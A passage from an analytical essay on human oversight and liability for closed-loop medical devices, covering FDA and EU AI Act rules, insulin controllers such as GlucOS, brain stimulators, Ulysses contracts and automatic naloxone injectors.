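Suppose a language model suggests a nightly insulin dose to a man with type 2 diabetes, who then injects it himself. This function is action-directing, and adding "talk to your doctor" wouldn't make it less so. The FDA also places this kind of advice, on adjusting basal insulin, high on its consequences axis, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

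If the same model controlled a pump, the function would become fully autonomous and the consequences would remain severe. The added risk depends on how many mistakes the man would have caught. Suppose 100,000 people use the software and, for each user, it proposes a dangerous dose once in every 10,000 nights, which averages ten dangerous doses a night. If users catch 80% of them, two people inject a dangerous dose. If the mistakes look plausible and users catch only 10%, nine people do, and the suggestion is almost as risky as automatic delivery.

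The activity axis lists health professionals as supervisors but has no separate position for a patient who supervises. A patient who approves each dose on a pump screen could count as either following advice or overseeing an action. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA is considering whether functions for patients carry more risk because patients may be less able to judge an output. This seems right for someone newly diagnosed, but a person who has dosed insulin for 30 years may judge a suggestion better than a general doctor could.

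*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the axes to the usual calculation of risk from the probability and severity of harm, because less oversight makes harm from a wrong output more likely. That holds when the overseer is awake, competent and has time to act, but not for an implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD), where waiting for approval would kill people.

UpDoc is a marketed app that gives insulin instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* explains that the app's language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose. According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the app, the clinician sets the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the rule for adjusting insulin. The company may later change how high a maximum dose clinicians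 can enter, under a plan that the FDA approved in advance, so it keeps some authority over a limit that appears to belong to the clinician.

#### Testing software like a doctor

The FDA is considering a "competency" approach modelled loosely on how doctors qualify. The company would first run the finished device through standard tests. It would then confirm the results with real patients or realistic cases, and the evidence required would depend on the device's risk. Innolitics lists ten test areas, including whether the software handles units correctly and whether it answers consistently when someone rephrases a question.

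One proposed testing method is "shadow deployment", in which the software runs in a working clinic but nobody acts on its output. This suits a program that reads X-rays. It is much less useful for insulin, because each dose changes the next glucose reading. If the shadow controller recommends 3 units and the patient receives 1, the next reading reflects the 1 unit and doesn't show the effect of giving 3. The controller's later recommendations are then based on the results of a different treatment. A company would still need simulations and, before letting the software deliver insulin, a supervised study.

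The FDA also asks what a device should be compared with. WSGR, a law firm, notes that one option is the care a patient would probably get without the device. For an overnight pump, that care may be a fixed basal rate with nobody watching, so a controller could be worth having even if an attentive specialist would do better.

The paper includes separate questions about agentic systems, which plan and carry out several steps and may use other software. Innolitics reports that one proposed test is whether such a system stops for human approval before an irreversible action. Insulin can't be taken back once a pump has delivered it, so applying this test literally would require approval up to 288 times a day. Designers would have to reserve approval for larger decisions, such as raising the maximum dose, and rely on fixed limits for the rest.

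#### What the public comments asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that they came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies. The American Medical Association called for risk-based oversight.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but wants objective criteria for placing a device on them. It argues that without such criteria, companies could describe similar products differently or design a product to fall just inside a category with lighter rules. It also wants the FDA to consider whether a qualified person reviews an output before anyone acts on it, and not to treat a product as riskier just because patients use it. The Chamber dislikes the word "competency" because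 it suggests human-like ability. The comparison with doctors is also weak because software can't be held accountable through the loss of a licence or a lawsuit, as a doctor can.

In *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, Vaidya (2026) reports that healthcare provider groups asked the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them. This argument is persuasive for hidden faults in a model, but less so when a clinician gives the device to an unsuitable patient or enters the wrong maximum dose.

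Another dispute is over when companies should produce their evidence. The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that works for device companies, strongly favours this. It argues that a study before launch tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. But monitoring finds harm only after patients have been exposed to it. At ten dangerous doses a night, a monthly review would come after about 300 of them. Accepting more uncertainty before sale makes more sense for software that drafts a report than for software that controls insulin.

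Lenz writes that the FDA has suggested this kind of trade before but has been reluctant to make it, and that the monitoring ideas may need new legal authority. Congress may change the rules anyway. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* describes a draft bill that would let the FDA review software changes on a rolling basis.

### Human oversight in Europe

European law deals with human control more directly. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

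- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong;
- stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse that output;
- interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state.

A medical device is high-risk under the EU AI Act if AI is the device itself or one of its safety components, and the device needs an independent assessment under the Medical Device Regulation. That regulation puts closed-loop systems in its strictest class when their built-in measurements largely determine treatment, so these systems always need an independent assessment. If a system also uses AI, the same assessment checks compliance with both laws.

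Article 14 probably won't apply to most controllers, because the Act doesn't cover software that only follows rules written by people, such as an ICD that gives a shock above a programmed heart rate. A neural-network insulin controller would fall under the Act, while conventional software that adapts to its user is harder to classify. Two pumps could therefore give the same dose at the same moment, but only one would legally require human oversight, because their makers wrote the software differently.

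The Medical Device Regulation applies to both pumps. It requires reliable software, protection against single faults, and alarms on devices that monitor a patient for life-threatening changes. It contains no general right to override the controller.

Article 14 also fits hospitals better than homes. The AI Act requires a "deployer", meaning an organization or professional that uses a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary skill, training and authority. This covers a hospital that runs an AI-controlled ventilator but not someone who wears an AI-controlled pump at home, because the definition excludes personal use. The manufacturer must still make oversight possible, but Article 14 doesn't require anyone to monitor the pump while the person wears it at home.

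#### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review. Its main effect on medical devices is to delay the Act's high-risk duties, including Article 14, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The duties apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, such as software used to decide which emergency patients to treat first.

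The European Commission proposed a larger change in December 2025, in a separate plan to simplify the rules for medical devices. It would move devices to a different list in the AI Act, so that the high-risk duties would reach them only through later device rules. The argument for this is that companies shouldn't have to satisfy two overlapping laws. But European law would lose its clearest statement that people must be able to overrule an automated treatment, unless the device rules adopted something similar.

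### Does a stop button protect someone who would die without the device?

The power to stop a device protects a patient only if the patient is safe once it has stopped. Many people can go without automatic insulin for an hour, but a person who depends on a pacemaker may have no heartbeat without it, so turning off the pulses can't count as halting in a safe state.

For such a patient, a stop command has to end the automatic decisions and start a fallback mode that continues treatment. The patient's safety depends on that fallback. If a learned controller setting a pacemaker's rate suddenly drove the heart at 150 beats a minute, a useful stop command would disconnect the controller and switch the pacemaker to a fixed 60. A heart pump could return to a speed a clinician had chosen, and staff could ventilate a patient by hand while they replaced a faulty ventilator.

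Somebody also has to be able to give the stop command, but the wearer may have fainted and a relative may not know the command exists. Making it easier to reach also makes it easier for a child or a confused patient to use by mistake. For a device that keeps someone alive, a regulator should therefore ask what treatment the patient would receive in the minute after someone pressed stop.

A stop command that always switches to backup pacing protects people from software errors, but it would leave a patient who exercises the right to refuse treatment with no way to end pacing. The device therefore also needs a way for a clinician to deactivate it fully, with safeguards that a quick safety command shouldn't have.

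### Suing the manufacturer

In the United States, an injured person's chance of suing successfully depends heavily on how the device reached the market. The leading case is the Supreme Court's 2008 decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic*. A doctor had inflated a balloon catheter beyond its rated pressure in Charles Riegel's artery, and the catheter burst. Riegel needed life support and emergency surgery. He and his wife sued Medtronic under state law over the catheter's design, manufacture and labelling.

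The Court ruled against them by eight votes to one. The catheter had gone through premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review, and federal law forbids states to impose safety requirements that differ from or add to the FDA's. The Court held that a successful lawsuit would impose such a requirement, so federal law blocked the claims, which is called pre-emption. Patients can still sue if the company broke the FDA's own rules and state law provides a matching claim, but these cases are hard to bring, partly because the company usually holds the evidence.

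Most devices reach the market by an easier route called 510(k), in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let a woman sue over a pacemaker lead cleared this way, because the FDA had mainly compared it with older products and hadn't set requirements for its design.

ICDs and brain stimulators generally need premarket approval, while the Tandem, Omnipod 5, iLet and twiist insulin systems came through 510(k) or a similar route. The insulin systems' makers can still argue for pre-emption where the FDA has set specific requirements for that type of device. Even so, an insulin user who can stop the pump will usually find it easier to sue than an ICD patient who cannot stop a shock, so the patients with the least authority over their treatment tend to have the weakest claims.

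A serious argument for pre-emption is that a jury sees the person a device injured but not the people the same design saved. One jury might punish a company because its ICD waited too long to give a shock, and the next might punish it because another ICD gave a shock too soon. The FDA can consider the patients harmed and the patients saved together. This justifies a single authority over design, but it isn't a reason for the injured patient to bear the cost of a compromise that benefits everyone else.

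#### The new European rules

The EU's new product liability directive keeps the older principle that a manufacturer must pay for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. It applies to products that go on the market after that date, so a person who already has an implant stays under the old rules.

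The directive explicitly covers software and its updates, as well as failures to provide necessary security updates. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect or causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. If several companies are liable for the same harm, any one of them may have to pay the full amount and can then recover a share from the others. That would help someone whose sensor, controller and pump came from different makers.

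Free open-source software developed outside a business is exempt, so people who build their own controller usually can't claim against the volunteers who wrote the software. Companies also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may restrict this defence.

European courts had already been fairly generous to people with implants. In a 2015 case involving Boston Scientific, the EU's Court of Justice held that if a group of pacemakers or implantable defibrillators (ICDs) has an abnormal risk of failure, a court may treat every device in the group as defective, even if the patient's own device hasn't failed. The ICDs in that case had a magnetic switch that let people overrule the device by suspending its shocks. The switch could stick in that position and leave the patient without treatment.

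#### When clinicians are negligent

A claim against a clinician normally requires proof that they fell below a reasonable professional standard and that this caused the harm. Pre-emption doesn't protect clinicians. A doctor could be negligent for programming an ICD with the wrong heart rate, ignoring a recall, or failing to explain before surgery that the patient won't be able to stop a shock.

Automation makes the standard of care harder to define. No reasonable clinician reviews every dose a pump gives, so a single bad dose is weak evidence of negligence. The evidence would be much stronger if the clinic had received records showing three months of overnight lows and nobody had opened them. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) describes a continuing US debate about who should be liable for AI in medical care, but liability is also unclear for clinicians who use conventional controllers.

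### Two injuries

#### A user overrides the controller

The impatient insulin user described earlier took 2.2 units instead of the suggested 1.0, although 1.2 units were still active. Suppose she then drives to work, passes out from low glucose and breaks her leg in a crash.

The override makes her partly responsible, but others may be responsible too. If the screen showed the active insulin and warned her, she has a weak claim against the manufacturer. If a software fault hid the 1.2 units, taking 2.2 units was reasonable given what she saw, and the manufacturer should bear most of the blame. If nobody at the clinic had taught her what active insulin means, the clinic may share the blame.

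If a court put her losses at $100,000 and found her 40% responsible, she would receive $60,000 in most US states. If her share rose to 60%, many states would award her nothing, while a few would still award $40,000. European courts can also reduce or refuse compensation when the injured person was at fault. Because her share of the fault affects her compensation, the pump's record of what it displayed may matter more to her claim than its record of what it delivered.

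#### A shock that nobody could stop

Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis was a thin lead that connected an ICD to the heart. Some of these leads fractured. A broken lead can produce electrical noise that the ICD wrongly detects as a dangerous heart rhythm, and the patient may receive repeated shocks while awake. Medtronic stopped selling the lead in October 2007, after doctors had implanted about 268,000 worldwide.

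The patients couldn't refuse the shocks, and their doctors could usually change the settings only after the first shocks. The ICD followed its programmed rules, but it was responding to a false signal. It is still fairly clear who should answer for the harm, because one company designed, made and sold the lead.

The patients sued, and their case was dismissed. In 2010 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal because the approval of the lead pre-empted their claims, which meant that courts could not hear them. Medtronic had by then agreed to pay 268 million dollars to settle lawsuits over the lead, without admitting fault. In Europe, patients could have relied on the abnormal failure rate of the whole group of leads, as in the Boston Scientific case.

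### Is there an accountability gap?

In a 2016 article in the *Cambridge Quarterly of Healthcare Ethics*, Philipp Kellmeyer and colleagues examined how closed-loop medical devices affect autonomy and accountability. They focused mainly on brain–computer interfaces, which translate the brain activity of people with severe paralysis into commands. These devices can give people back some control over their lives, but they can also make it unclear who is accountable for what happens.

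In a hypothetical case, a paralysed woman's implant controls a robotic arm, which knocks hot tea over her carer. She may not have intended the movement, the engineers never chose it, and her doctor was elsewhere. The software determined the final movement but can't be blamed or punished. If nobody both controlled the movement and could have foreseen it, there may be nobody to answer for the harm.

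Kellmeyer and colleagues propose a new ethical and legal framework and stress informed consent and refusal as ways to strengthen accountability. Consent helps establish which risks a patient knew about and accepted. But it does little for the carer, who never agreed to anything. It also doesn't cover the risks of a badly made device if the patient only accepted those of a well-made one.

#### Would better logs close it?

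Logs narrow the gap by supplying missing facts, such as whether the user or the controller ordered a dose. They are less useful when the device's own information was wrong, as with the leaking Omnipods. A log also can't show whether the woman with the robotic arm meant to move or only imagined moving, though it might record that the software calculated a 70% probability of a movement command.

A complete record does not settle who should have prevented the harm. If the software acted on a 70% estimate, somebody chose to let it act at 70%. Requiring 95% would have prevented some accidents but also made the arm ignore many of her real commands. People can question whoever made that design decision, even when nobody intended the particular movement.

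#### Would manufacturer liability close it?

Strict liability avoids much of the problem of assigning responsibility, because the injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone intended or foresaw the harm. This also works for learned software whose maker can't explain a particular decision. Under the new EU directive, the liability gap should be fairly small for commercial devices. In the United States it remains large for devices with premarket approval, mostly because of federal pre-emption rather than automation.

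Liability works less well when a good device harms someone while performing as expected. Suppose a new insulin controller prevents 100 severe lows a year among its users and causes 10 others. The regulator would be right to approve it, and a court might reasonably find no defect. Ten people are still injured, and they may never know that the controller caused their low, because each could have had one anyway. Liability also fails when the company has gone out of business.

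#### Would no-fault compensation close it?

New Zealand compensates people for injuries from medical treatment, including some implant failures, without requiring them to prove fault. In return, they generally can't sue for compensation. Such a scheme could pay the ICD patient with a broken lead without a ten-year legal dispute over pre-emption. But New Zealand excludes ordinary consequences of treatment, and claimants still have to show that the treatment caused the injury.

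No-fault compensation is better at settling who pays for an injury than at making anyone explain what went wrong. A company that doesn't bear the cost also has less reason to improve its product. A scheme could reduce both problems by charging manufacturers according to the injuries their devices cause and by publishing its findings.

The United States has a no-fault programme for vaccine injuries, funded by a small tax on each dose. A similar charge on devices with premarket approval would be fair in return for pre-emption. Companies would keep their protection from juries that disagree about a shock threshold, and a patient with a broken lead could claim compensation from the fund.

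## How should a conflict be settled?

Courts and compensation schemes deal with a conflict after it has hurt someone. A device needs a rule for the conflict itself, because when the person asks for one dose and the controller calculates another, the pump still has to deliver something. Designers have four main options:

- The person always prevails.
- The controller prevails, provided its command stays inside limits that people fixed in advance.
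- The device blends the two commands.
- A safety filter checks the predicted result of the person's command. A safe command passes unchanged, and the filter replaces an unsafe one with the nearest safe one.

All four work with conventional control software.

### One insulin dose under four rules

In this simplified case, a person's glucose is 250 mg/dL, the target is 110, and the floor (the lowest acceptable value) is 70. Each unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50, and no insulin from earlier doses is still active. The controller calculates a dose of (250 − 110) ÷ 50 = 2.8 units, but the person asks for 6.

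A blend is a weighted average, where a is the person's share of the decision, from 0 to 1:

u = a × person + (1 − a) × controller

With equal shares, the dose is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 2.8 = 4.4 units. The filter looks for the dose closest to 6 that keeps the prediction at or above the floor:

250 − 50u ≥ 70

That dose is 3.6 units. The last column below shows what happens if the person is about to eat a meal that will raise their glucose by 150 mg/dL and hasn't entered it in the pump.

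| Rule | Dose (units) | Glucose without a meal | Glucose with the unreported meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person prevails | 6.0 | −50 | 100 |
| Controller prevails | 2.8 | 110 | 260 |
| Equal blend | 4.4 | 30 | 180 |
| Safety filter | 3.6 | 70 | 220 |

Glucose can't fall to −50. The number means the person would urgently need sugar and could die without it. With the meal, though, the person's request is the best of the four.

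Always giving the person the final say respects that it's their body and makes use of what only they know. But low glucose can make someone confused enough to ask for more insulin, and under this rule they would get it when they are least able to decide. Limiting the rule to people with decision-making capacity would help, but a pump cannot assess capacity.

Letting the controller prevail within fixed limits suits someone who is asleep. But limits can't stop a wrong command unless it is also extreme. A controller could leave glucose at 260 mg/dL after every large dinner without breaking a limit, and the person who knew about the dinner would have no say. *Freedom of Thought and Mental Integrity* imagines a more disturbing case, in which closed-loop brain stimulation counteracts someone's grief at a funeral against their will. Every change in the current could still be within the clinician's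 limits.

Blending makes sense when a driver and a steering assistant both hold the wheel, because each can sense the other's force and adjust, but it's a poor way to choose a drug dose. With an equal blend, the predicted glucose is 30, even though the controller's own dose was safe. Reducing the person's share to a quarter would lower the dose to 3.6 units, but if the person then asked for 10, the same share would give 4.6 units and a predicted glucose of 20. A person who understood the formula could also exaggerate, for example by asking for 9.2 units under equal shares to get the 6 they wanted. Some treatments can't be averaged at all, since half a defibrillator shock may hurt without stopping the rhythm. If a blended dose harms someone, it's also harder to say who should answer for the harm, because neither party chose that dose.

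The filter interferes less. If the person had asked for 3 units, they would have received 3. But the filter still withheld 2.4 units that the person needed for the meal.

### A filter is only as good as its information

If the person had entered the meal, the filter would have started from 400 mg/dL instead of 250. Its limit would have been (400 − 70) ÷ 50 = 6.6 units, and the request for 6 would have passed unchanged. People therefore need to be able to correct the prediction as well as ask for a dose.

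Some users already enter made-up carbohydrates to get more insulin, so a filter that accepts every meal entry will approve almost any dose for someone willing to invent a meal. If the filter ignores the entries, though, it can't account for real food. One compromise is to give 3.6 units at once and the other 2.4 when glucose starts to rise, but insulin under the skin acts slowly, so glucose would peak higher after the meal.

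Engineers can prove that some filters keep a system safe, but only under certain conditions. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that controls physical machines, lists them for filters based on "control barrier functions", which limit how fast a system may approach an unsafe state. Most of the conditions are hard to guarantee for insulin:

- **The system starts in a safe state.** If glucose is already 60, the filter can cut the dose to zero, but the person still needs sugar.
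- **The model is correct.** If exercise doubles the effect of insulin, 3.6 units will lower glucose by 360 mg/dL instead of 180.
- **A safe command is always available.** An ordinary insulin pump can't raise glucose or take insulin back.
- **The timing is consistent.** A dose keeps working for hours after the filter has checked it.

The survey also describes predictive safety filters, which allow a command only if the system could still reach a safe state afterwards by following a backup plan. An insulin pump's only backup plan is to stop delivery, so the filter would have to check whether glucose would stay above 70 if the pump gave the proposed dose and then no more insulin.

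A filter also gives authority to whoever sets its limits. *Inverse Optimal Safety Filters* (2021) distinguishes between the operator who gives a command, the designer of the ordinary controller and the designer of the filter. Only the filter's designer knows the safe region, so the operator may ask for something outside it without realizing. An insulin user in that position would ask for 6 units, get 3.6 and not know why. The pump should at least show the prediction that led it to reduce the dose.

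The more serious objection is that a filter can make a choice about acceptable risk look like a fact about safety. With a floor of 70 the limit is 3.6 units, and with a floor of 100 it is 3.0. Someone about to drive might want the higher floor, and someone planning a pregnancy might accept the lower one. If the manufacturer fixes the floor, it settles part of the disagreement in advance, without the user.

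### GlucOS and the untrusted controller

The same idea can protect a person from the controller. GlucOS is an experimental iPhone app for insulin delivery from the University of California, Davis. Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, in *GlucOS*, describe how it lets people use any dosing software they like, including a neural network, without having to trust it. The app repeats these steps every five minutes:

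1. The untrusted controller forecasts glucose and proposes a rate of insulin delivery.
2. A simple conventional controller calculates its own rate from the sensor and pump data.
3. The app works out how much more insulin the untrusted controller has given over the past three hours than the simple one would have.
4. If the difference is within a limit, the pump follows the untrusted controller. If not, the app adjusts the command to fit.

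The limit is three hours' worth of background insulin. For someone who needs 1 unit an hour, the untrusted controller can get at most 3 units ahead. If it is already 2.8 units ahead and proposes another 0.5, the app allows 0.2.

Venugopalan and colleagues reason that all correct dosing algorithms give about the same total insulin over a full cycle of digestion and differ mainly in timing. A controller that predicts a meal can therefore give some of the insulin early. If the meal never comes, the glucose the body releases in the background should use up the extra insulin over the next three hours, provided the pump cuts later doses to compensate.

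#### What the proofs cover

The researchers used formal verification, which proves mathematically that code meets a written specification. They checked 31 properties of eight critical functions and found nine bugs. Seven involved invalid commands, such as a negative dose, and none was in the core dosing calculations. The code that restrains the untrusted controller is only 25 lines long, which makes formal verification practical.

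The team translated the app's code by hand into a language suited to proofs, so a translation mistake could leave an error in the app undetected. The proofs also assume that sensor readings are within 10% of the true value and pump records within 1%. A sensor can meet the FDA's standard and still be off by more than 10%, and a leaking pump would violate the assumption about pump records.

GlucOS has another check for when its model of the body is wrong. If glucose after 30 minutes is more than 30 mg/dL below the level the app calculated, the app stops automatic insulin. For example, it would stop if the app calculated a fall of 20 mg/dL and glucose fell by 55 mg/dL. If the mismatch lasts more than two hours, the app alerts the user and switches to manual delivery.

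The user is the last safeguard against low glucose, because they can eat sugar and the pump can't do that for them. The app fits a line to the last 20 minutes of readings and warns the user if glucose is likely to be low within 15 minutes. In an early version the warnings depended on an internet connection, and one participant stopped getting them on a canoeing trip. The researchers then moved the warnings into the main app.

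#### Simulations and seven users

The researchers tested the dose limits on 21 virtual people.

| Controller | Average time in range |
|---|---|
| Simple controller alone | 82.5% |
| Learned controller without limits | 88.4% |
| Learned controller with limits | 86.8% |
| Controller giving ten times the learned controller's dose, without limits | 0% |
| The same controller with limits | 78.2% |

The limits reduced the learned controller's time in range by less than two percentage points and kept glucose control fairly ordinary during an attack that would otherwise have been lethal. This is good evidence for the design, within what the simulator could represent. Time in range doesn't show how much of the remaining 22% of the time glucose was dangerously low, and the simulator couldn't reproduce sudden changes in the body, so it didn't test the 30-minute check.

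Seven people used GlucOS in daily life, but only one let it deliver insulin. The other six were students who used its low-glucose warnings for two months alongside their usual alarms. Their time below 70 mg/dL fell from 2.7% to 1.6% (about 39 minutes a day to 23), and it fell for all six. There was no comparison group, and people may watch their glucose more closely during a study.

The seventh person, whom the researchers call Bob, began with the simple controller and later switched to the learned one. In the one reported week of learned control, his time in range was 97.2%, up from 96.3%, and he had no low glucose. The pump used the learned controller's command 40% of the time and the simple controller's 27%, and the two agreed the rest of the time. By July 2025 Bob had replaced the learned controller with a rule-based one.

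Bob's experience shows that the system can run outside a laboratory, but it provides almost no evidence about rare harm. At a rate of 10 severe lows per 100 person-years, one person would have about a 1 in 500 chance of a severe low in a week. Bob also had excellent blood sugar control to begin with, and nobody attacked his controller. The 30-minute check was tested more thoroughly. Over 90 days it found a mismatch 9% of the time, though never for longer than 65 minutes. The researchers looked closely at one week and traced all five mismatches to exercise.

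### Deciding with other people

Engineering rules determine which command takes effect, while ethicists have paid more attention to how the people involved should treat each other. Klein (2015), in *Models of the patient-machine-clinician relationship in closed-loop machine neuromodulation*, starts from Ezekiel and Linda Emanuel's four models of the doctor-patient relationship, in which the doctor decides for the patient, supplies the facts, helps the patient work out what they value, or discusses with them what is worth valuing. Klein thinks these models suit stimulators that don't respond to the brain, but that closed-loop devices, which do respond, may need others. He explores a design model, a customer service model and a quality monitoring model.

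Suppose a patient wants more current than an adaptive stimulator delivers. A clinician who thinks like a designer might rework the control rule with the patient. One who thinks in terms of customer service might try to satisfy the request, and one who monitors quality might check whether the device is working properly. This is only one way to apply Klein's labels, but it shows why none would be enough alone. Satisfying the request could worsen a patient's mania if the stimulation is causing it, and a clinician who relies on a quality check could dismiss a patient's misery because her recordings look normal.

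Klein suggests keeping in mind Aristotle's ideal of friendship, in which each person wants what is good for the other for the other's own sake. A clinician with that attitude could refuse the manic patient and still believe the miserable one. The ideal is a good guide to how a clinician should behave, but it is no help in deciding what an automated controller should do in the middle of the night.

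Relational autonomy is the idea that people govern their own lives partly through their relationships, so help from others can strengthen their autonomy. Muñoz and colleagues apply this idea to adaptive brain stimulation. They suggest that patients choose a caregiver to help, and that patients and clinicians discuss during the consent process when each of them should step in. One researcher they interviewed also wanted patients and caregivers to help write the policies on control and safety.

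Relatives may have their own reasons for wanting the current changed, so it would be safer to let a caregiver call the clinic or lower the current temporarily than to let the caregiver choose the settings.

Another of the researchers wondered whether anyone can really consent to stimulation that changes from moment to moment. In practice, the patient has to consent in advance to the control rule and its limits, which is fairly straightforward unless they later object.

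### Can people bind their later selves?

Psychiatrists and lawyers use the term "Ulysses contract", or self-binding directive, for a person's instruction that they be treated later even if they refuse at the time. The name comes from Homer's *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus (Ulysses) has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and tells them not to release him even if he begs. An ordinary advance directive about switching off a heart device usually applies when the patient can no longer communicate, whereas a self-binding directive is meant to override what the patient says at the time.

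*Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that the patient and a member of the treatment team both sign the directive, and that the patient can't revoke it in the circumstances it was written for. Dutch law explicitly provides for such directives, while German law doesn't.

The case for advance decisions is strongest in bipolar disorder. Gergel and Owen (2015), in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, argue that someone who knows from past episodes that mania will almost certainly do them enormous damage may rationally prefer to have trusted people enforce treatment, even if that is traumatic.

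But timing creates a dilemma. A directive does the most good if clinicians act at the first signs of mania, when the patient may still have capacity. If they wait until capacity has clearly gone, the patient may already have spent their savings. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* identifies this dilemma as the main concern about the directives. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* objects more sharply that these contracts are usually meant to apply when the patient is probably still legally competent. Enforcing one then means overruling a competent adult on the basis of their earlier instructions.

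Brain stimulation makes a conflict harder to settle because the treatment may have changed the person who objects. A 2025 review, *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, reports that such changes raise the question of which version of the self consented, and that some scholars want clinicians to respect both versions. A person who has never had stimulation also can't know what it will feel like, whereas someone with bipolar disorder can often draw on earlier episodes.

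Written instructions could still help in a case like that of the Dutch patient who was manic with stimulation and bedridden without it. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* points out that the suggestion he felt more authentic while manic is a philosopher's interpretation, not his own testimony. A statement written before surgery would at least give doctors some of the patient's own words.

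A reasonable directive for a brain stimulator would name specific signs. For instance, a patient might instruct the clinic to lower the current if he spends more than a set amount in a week and both his wife and his neurologist think he is manic. The directive should expire after a year or two unless he renews it, and he should be able to cancel it while he is well. If he has capacity and still objects to the change, the directive should count as strong evidence of what he values, but it shouldn't settle the matter.

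### Naloxone as a test of advance consent

An opioid overdose kills by slowing or stopping a person's breathing. Naloxone reverses it quickly, but somebody has to give it. *Closed-loop wearable naloxone injector system* (Chan, Iyer and colleagues, 2021) cites research in which up to 52% of fatal overdoses happened when the person was alone. Several groups are developing devices that detect an overdose and give naloxone automatically. The user agrees, while well, to be treated later when they can't respond.

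Chan and colleagues built an injector that sticks to the abdomen. Two motion sensors track breathing, and a small motor presses the injection button if all movement stops for 15 seconds. Two implants add a way for the user to cancel the dose. *An autonomous implantable device for the prevention of death from opioid overdose* (Ciatti, Vázquez-Guardado and colleagues, 2024) describes one of them, the Naloximeter. The other, iSOS, buzzes and alerts the user's phone before it acts, according to the Harvard Gazette (2024).

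| Device | What triggers it | Chance to cancel | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wearable injector | No breathing or other movement | None in the prototype | Healthy volunteers who held their breath |
| Naloximeter | Falling oxygen in the tissue and little movement | 10 seconds, on a phone | Rats and pigs |
| iSOS | Breathing, heart rate, temperature and blood oxygen | An alert on the phone | Pigs |

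The iSOS implant revived 24 of 25 overdosed pigs, according to Scimex's *Implantable device detects opioid overdose and automatically administers naloxone in animal trials*. The National Council for Mental Wellbeing's *Innovative Devices for Overdose Prevention* (2025) listed an implant and the wearable injector as still in development.

#### Why this consent is easier to respect

An unconscious person isn't refusing anything, so the injection doesn't override a refusal, as enforcing a Ulysses contract might. The 10-second warning tests whether the user is conscious, as the buttons on a wearable defibrillator do. According to Scimex, permanent brain damage occurs about three minutes into an overdose, so the warning takes up about a twentieth of the time available.

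The warning matters because a false alarm could lead the device to inject naloxone into someone who depends on opioids, which can cause sudden withdrawal. For that reason, Chan and colleagues tested the sensors without injecting naloxone, on 25 people at a supervised injection site in Vancouver. They suggest that a later version could send a phone alert and inject only if the user didn't respond.

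#### Where it gets harder

Being able to tap a phone doesn't prove capacity, because opioids and low oxygen can cloud a person's judgement while they are still awake. Suppose a woman cancels the injection because she fears withdrawal and thinks the alarm is false, then stops breathing two minutes later. She was refusing treatment for what she thought was a false alarm, so the device should check again and treat her if she no longer responds. If she had asked in advance for the device to ignore her cancellations, that would be a Ulysses contract, with the difficulties discussed earlier.

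The consent also has to be free. Ciatti and colleagues imagine giving people the implant just before they leave treatment for opioid addiction, when the risk of a fatal overdose is especially high. The timing makes medical sense, but a patient might agree because she thinks the staff will otherwise delay her release. Clinics could reduce this pressure by setting the release date before they offer the implant.

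Consent to naloxone doesn't automatically cover everything else the device does, such as the Naloximeter's alerts to first responders. In a study of another overdose sensor, *Use of a Shoulder-Mounted Wearable Sensor Prototype Designed to Detect Opioid-Related Overdose*, participants wanted to hide the device from people who might suspect it was for police surveillance. Users should be able to accept the drug and choose separately whom the device alerts.

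A newer patch reacts to fentanyl itself instead of to failing breathing. Researchers have tested it only in the laboratory and in mice (Pharmacy Times, 2026). Depending on how much fentanyl triggers it, the patch might block a dose that the user would have survived, and someone who agreed to be rescued from an overdose may not have agreed to that.

People also need to know how well a device works before they rely on it. The injector that Chan and colleagues used takes nine minutes to deliver its full dose, which they acknowledge is too slow for an emergency. In one test by Ciatti and colleagues, a version that released naloxone under the skin without a catheter failed to rescue a pig, which the researchers then had to treat by hand.

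In *Willingness to use a wearable device capable of detecting and reversing overdose*, 76% of 97 people who used opioids in Philadelphia said they would wear such a device. A larger survey described in *Overdose Alert and Response Technologies* found that 53% of 1,061 people said they would wear a patch that detected an overdose and alerted others. Both surveys asked about devices that people couldn't yet buy, so the results are better evidence of interest than of whether people would still be wearing one after six months.

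### Five criteria and three decisions

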